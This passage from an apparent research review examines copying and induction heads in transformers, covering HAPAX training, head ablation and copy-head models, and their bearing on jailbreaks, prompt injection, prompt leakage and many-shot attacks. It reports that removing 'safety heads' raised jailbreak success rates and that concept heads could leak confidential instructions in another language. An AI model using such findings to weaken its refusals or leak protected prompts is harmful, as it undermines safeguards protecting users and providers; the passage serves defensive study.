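The sentence-level results show that copying can help or hurt, depending on whether the demonstrations include the right label. When a task has only a few possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", the right one often appears among the demonstrations, and the ordinary model gains by choosing from the labels it has seen. When the right label is missing, choosing this way produces a wrong answer, and the model's accuracy falls to 4.7%. The researchers regard the test with the label missing as the better measure of learning. A company that classifies messages would care more about the test with the label present, because its prompts normally show the possible labels.

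HAPAX was also worse at general prediction. After 5,000 steps, its average NLL per token was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. This is equivalent to choosing among about 43 equally likely tokens instead of 14. Most of the gap seems to come from repeated text. HAPAX had the lower loss by the end of training at positions that copying could not predict. An automated judge also rated its text as fluent more often, because the ordinary model fell into loops early. However, the ordinary model was a poor baseline for fluency, since the judge rated 84% of its samples as not fluent.

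Function-vector heads and concept heads still formed under HAPAX, and abstractive tasks still depended on the function-vector heads. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little for learning from ten demonstrations.

### Removing heads from a finished model

A developer who doesn't want to train a new model could switch off copying heads in an existing one. Feucht and colleagues did this to token induction heads by replacing each head's output with its average output on ordinary text. With these heads switched off, Llama 2 paraphrased text, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a four-line loop in a short Python program as a single expression while preserving what the program did.

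A developer might accept a paraphrased sentence but not a paraphrased password or citation. An attacker often needs only the meaning, and the meaning that concept heads carry is not tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues took the output of these heads while a model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote "child" in Chinese. A confidential instruction could in principle leak in another language through the same heads.

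Researchers can also easily overestimate what a single head does. In tests on small models, *Reading Without a Reader* compared removing the top induction head with removing 24 random heads. Removing the top head had a clearly larger effect in one OPT model and two Pythia models, but a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family.

The closest test against an actual attack is in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), which studies a jailbreak that relies on a model's tendency to continue text. The researchers identified continuation heads, which promote the harmful continuation, and safety heads, which support refusal. They set the output of three heads at a time to zero in Llama 2 7B Chat. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

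| Set of requests | No change | Continuation heads removed | Random heads removed | Safety heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% | 34.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% | 75.0% |

Removing the continuation heads stopped some of the successful attacks, while removing random heads made almost no difference. At least 70% of the successful attacks still worked without the continuation heads. Removing safety heads changed the results more on every test. The researchers did not establish that the continuation heads are induction heads, so the experiment supports the idea that continuing and refusing compete, but does not show that the two-step copying circuit is responsible.

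Other experiments suggest that this approach may need a separate list of heads for each attack. *ASGuard* (2025) identified heads involved in a jailbreak that puts harmful requests in the past tense. Switching them off lowered the attack's success rate by 4–13%, compared with 1–2% for random heads. Switching off heads that handle time in general had a negligible effect, even though the attack relies on tense. The paper also identified lists of heads for two other jailbreaks.

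*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that fully removing selected heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks and mostly preserved ordinary behaviour, but halving or doubling their output had weak and inconsistent effects. It also reports that harmful wrappers around a request drew attention towards the wrapper equally whether or not the model complied, which is evidence against the idea that models comply because they attend less to the request. Researchers can also let training set the strength of heads instead of choosing it by hand, and *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that learned attention gates improve robustness to prompt injection.

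### Giving copying its own component

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) takes the opposite approach to HAPAX and makes copying easier. A transformer normally ends with a matrix that turns its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the paper's largest model, this matrix turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into 49,152 scores. Godey and Artzi argue that this difference in size makes copying hard to learn, because most of the training signal is lost on its way back through the matrix.

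They therefore added a copy head after the last layer. Like an attention head, it compares the current position with earlier ones and gives each a weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$. Unlike an ordinary attention head, it turns these weights directly into probabilities for the tokens at those positions:

$$p_{\text{copy}}(v)=\sum_{\tau \le t\,:\,x_\tau=v}\alpha_t(\tau)$$

The final prediction mixes this with the ordinary one:

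$$p(v)=(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(v)+\lambda_t\,p_{\text{copy}}(v),\qquad \lambda_t=c_t(1-s_t)$$

The gate $c_t$ is the probability the model gives to a special copy token, which never appears in its output. The term $s_t$ lets the copy head copy nothing when no earlier token fits. If $c_t$ is 0.6 and $s_t$ is 0.25, then $\lambda_t$ is 0.45. A token with an ordinary probability of 0.2 and a copy probability of 0.8 then has a final probability of $0.55\times0.2+0.45\times0.8=0.47$.

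Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The copy head added about 3% to the computation in the largest model. When a random sequence appeared twice, the copy-head models with full attention predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length, while ordinary models got worse as the distance between the copies grew. On 128-token sequences, the rest of the network had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Much of the copying had moved to the copy head, although nothing in the training required this.

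### What a defender might do with a copy head

In an ordinary transformer, a defender has to infer copying from attention patterns spread over many heads. With the copy head, a defender can read it from two numbers, which Godey and Artzi used to study their models. The security uses that follow are conjecture, since nobody appears to have tested them.

A provider could record where each copied token came from. Godey and Artzi describe an exact way of generating text in two stages. The software first samples from the ordinary vocabulary plus the copy token. If it draws the copy token, it then chooses an earlier position to copy from. Logging these choices would let the provider see when an answer was reproducing the system prompt or a web page, even if an attacker had split the text across several answers.

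The provider could also block the copy head from pointing at certain positions, such as those of a secret key. This would make verbatim leaks harder, but they could still happen because the ordinary output can produce any token and the network keeps a few induction heads. Concept heads could also still pass on the meaning. Training with the restriction in place might also cause the rest of the network to learn to copy again.

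A more ambitious use of the copy head would keep untrusted documents away from the rest of the model. Godey and Artzi tested an arrangement in which the model processes each document separately. When it then answers a question, only the copy head can attend to the documents and supply words from them. After fine-tuning on questions that require combining two paragraphs, these models kept 90–97% of their accuracy when five irrelevant paragraphs accompanied the right ones. An instruction hidden in a document would be less likely to affect what the model does, but it still could, because each copied word becomes part of the output that the model reads before writing the next word. The arrangement also suits short factual answers much better than summaries.

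Without such restrictions, a copy head might make leaks worse. Godey and Artzi warn that their models may reproduce sensitive or copyrighted text from the input more faithfully.

### Whether copying is too useful to cut

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, in which case a developer could not remove one without harming the other. The experiments with HAPAX suggest that the trade-off is more uneven, because a model can lose most of its exact copying and still learn abstractive tasks from examples, but it loses the ability to quote, find names and choose among labels in the prompt. Consistent with this, copy heads raised accuracy before fine-tuning by 16 to 29 points on a test of classifying questions from examples, where the model can copy the label. After fine-tuning on conversations, copy-head models also did better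 on average at mathematics, coding and following instructions.

The objection is therefore strong for exact copying, which users depend on, and weaker for in-context learning as a whole. But many-shot jailbreaking probably uses the same in-context learning that survives HAPAX, so a developer could lose exact copying and gain little protection against that attack. The approach is more promising against leaked prompts, self-copying worms and skewed labels, because they seem to depend more on reusing particular tokens.

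No published study appears to have tested HAPAX, copy heads or Wang and colleagues' induction-head adjustment against repeated-word extraction, many-shot jailbreaking, poisoned examples or forged turns. Some of these tests would be straightforward because the HAPAX and copy-head teams have released their models. Researchers could put a random secret in the prompt and count how often each model reveals it, or flip some of the labels in the demonstrations and compare how much each model's performance drops. Jailbreak tests would take longer because models without safety training would first have to be trained to refuse harmful requests.
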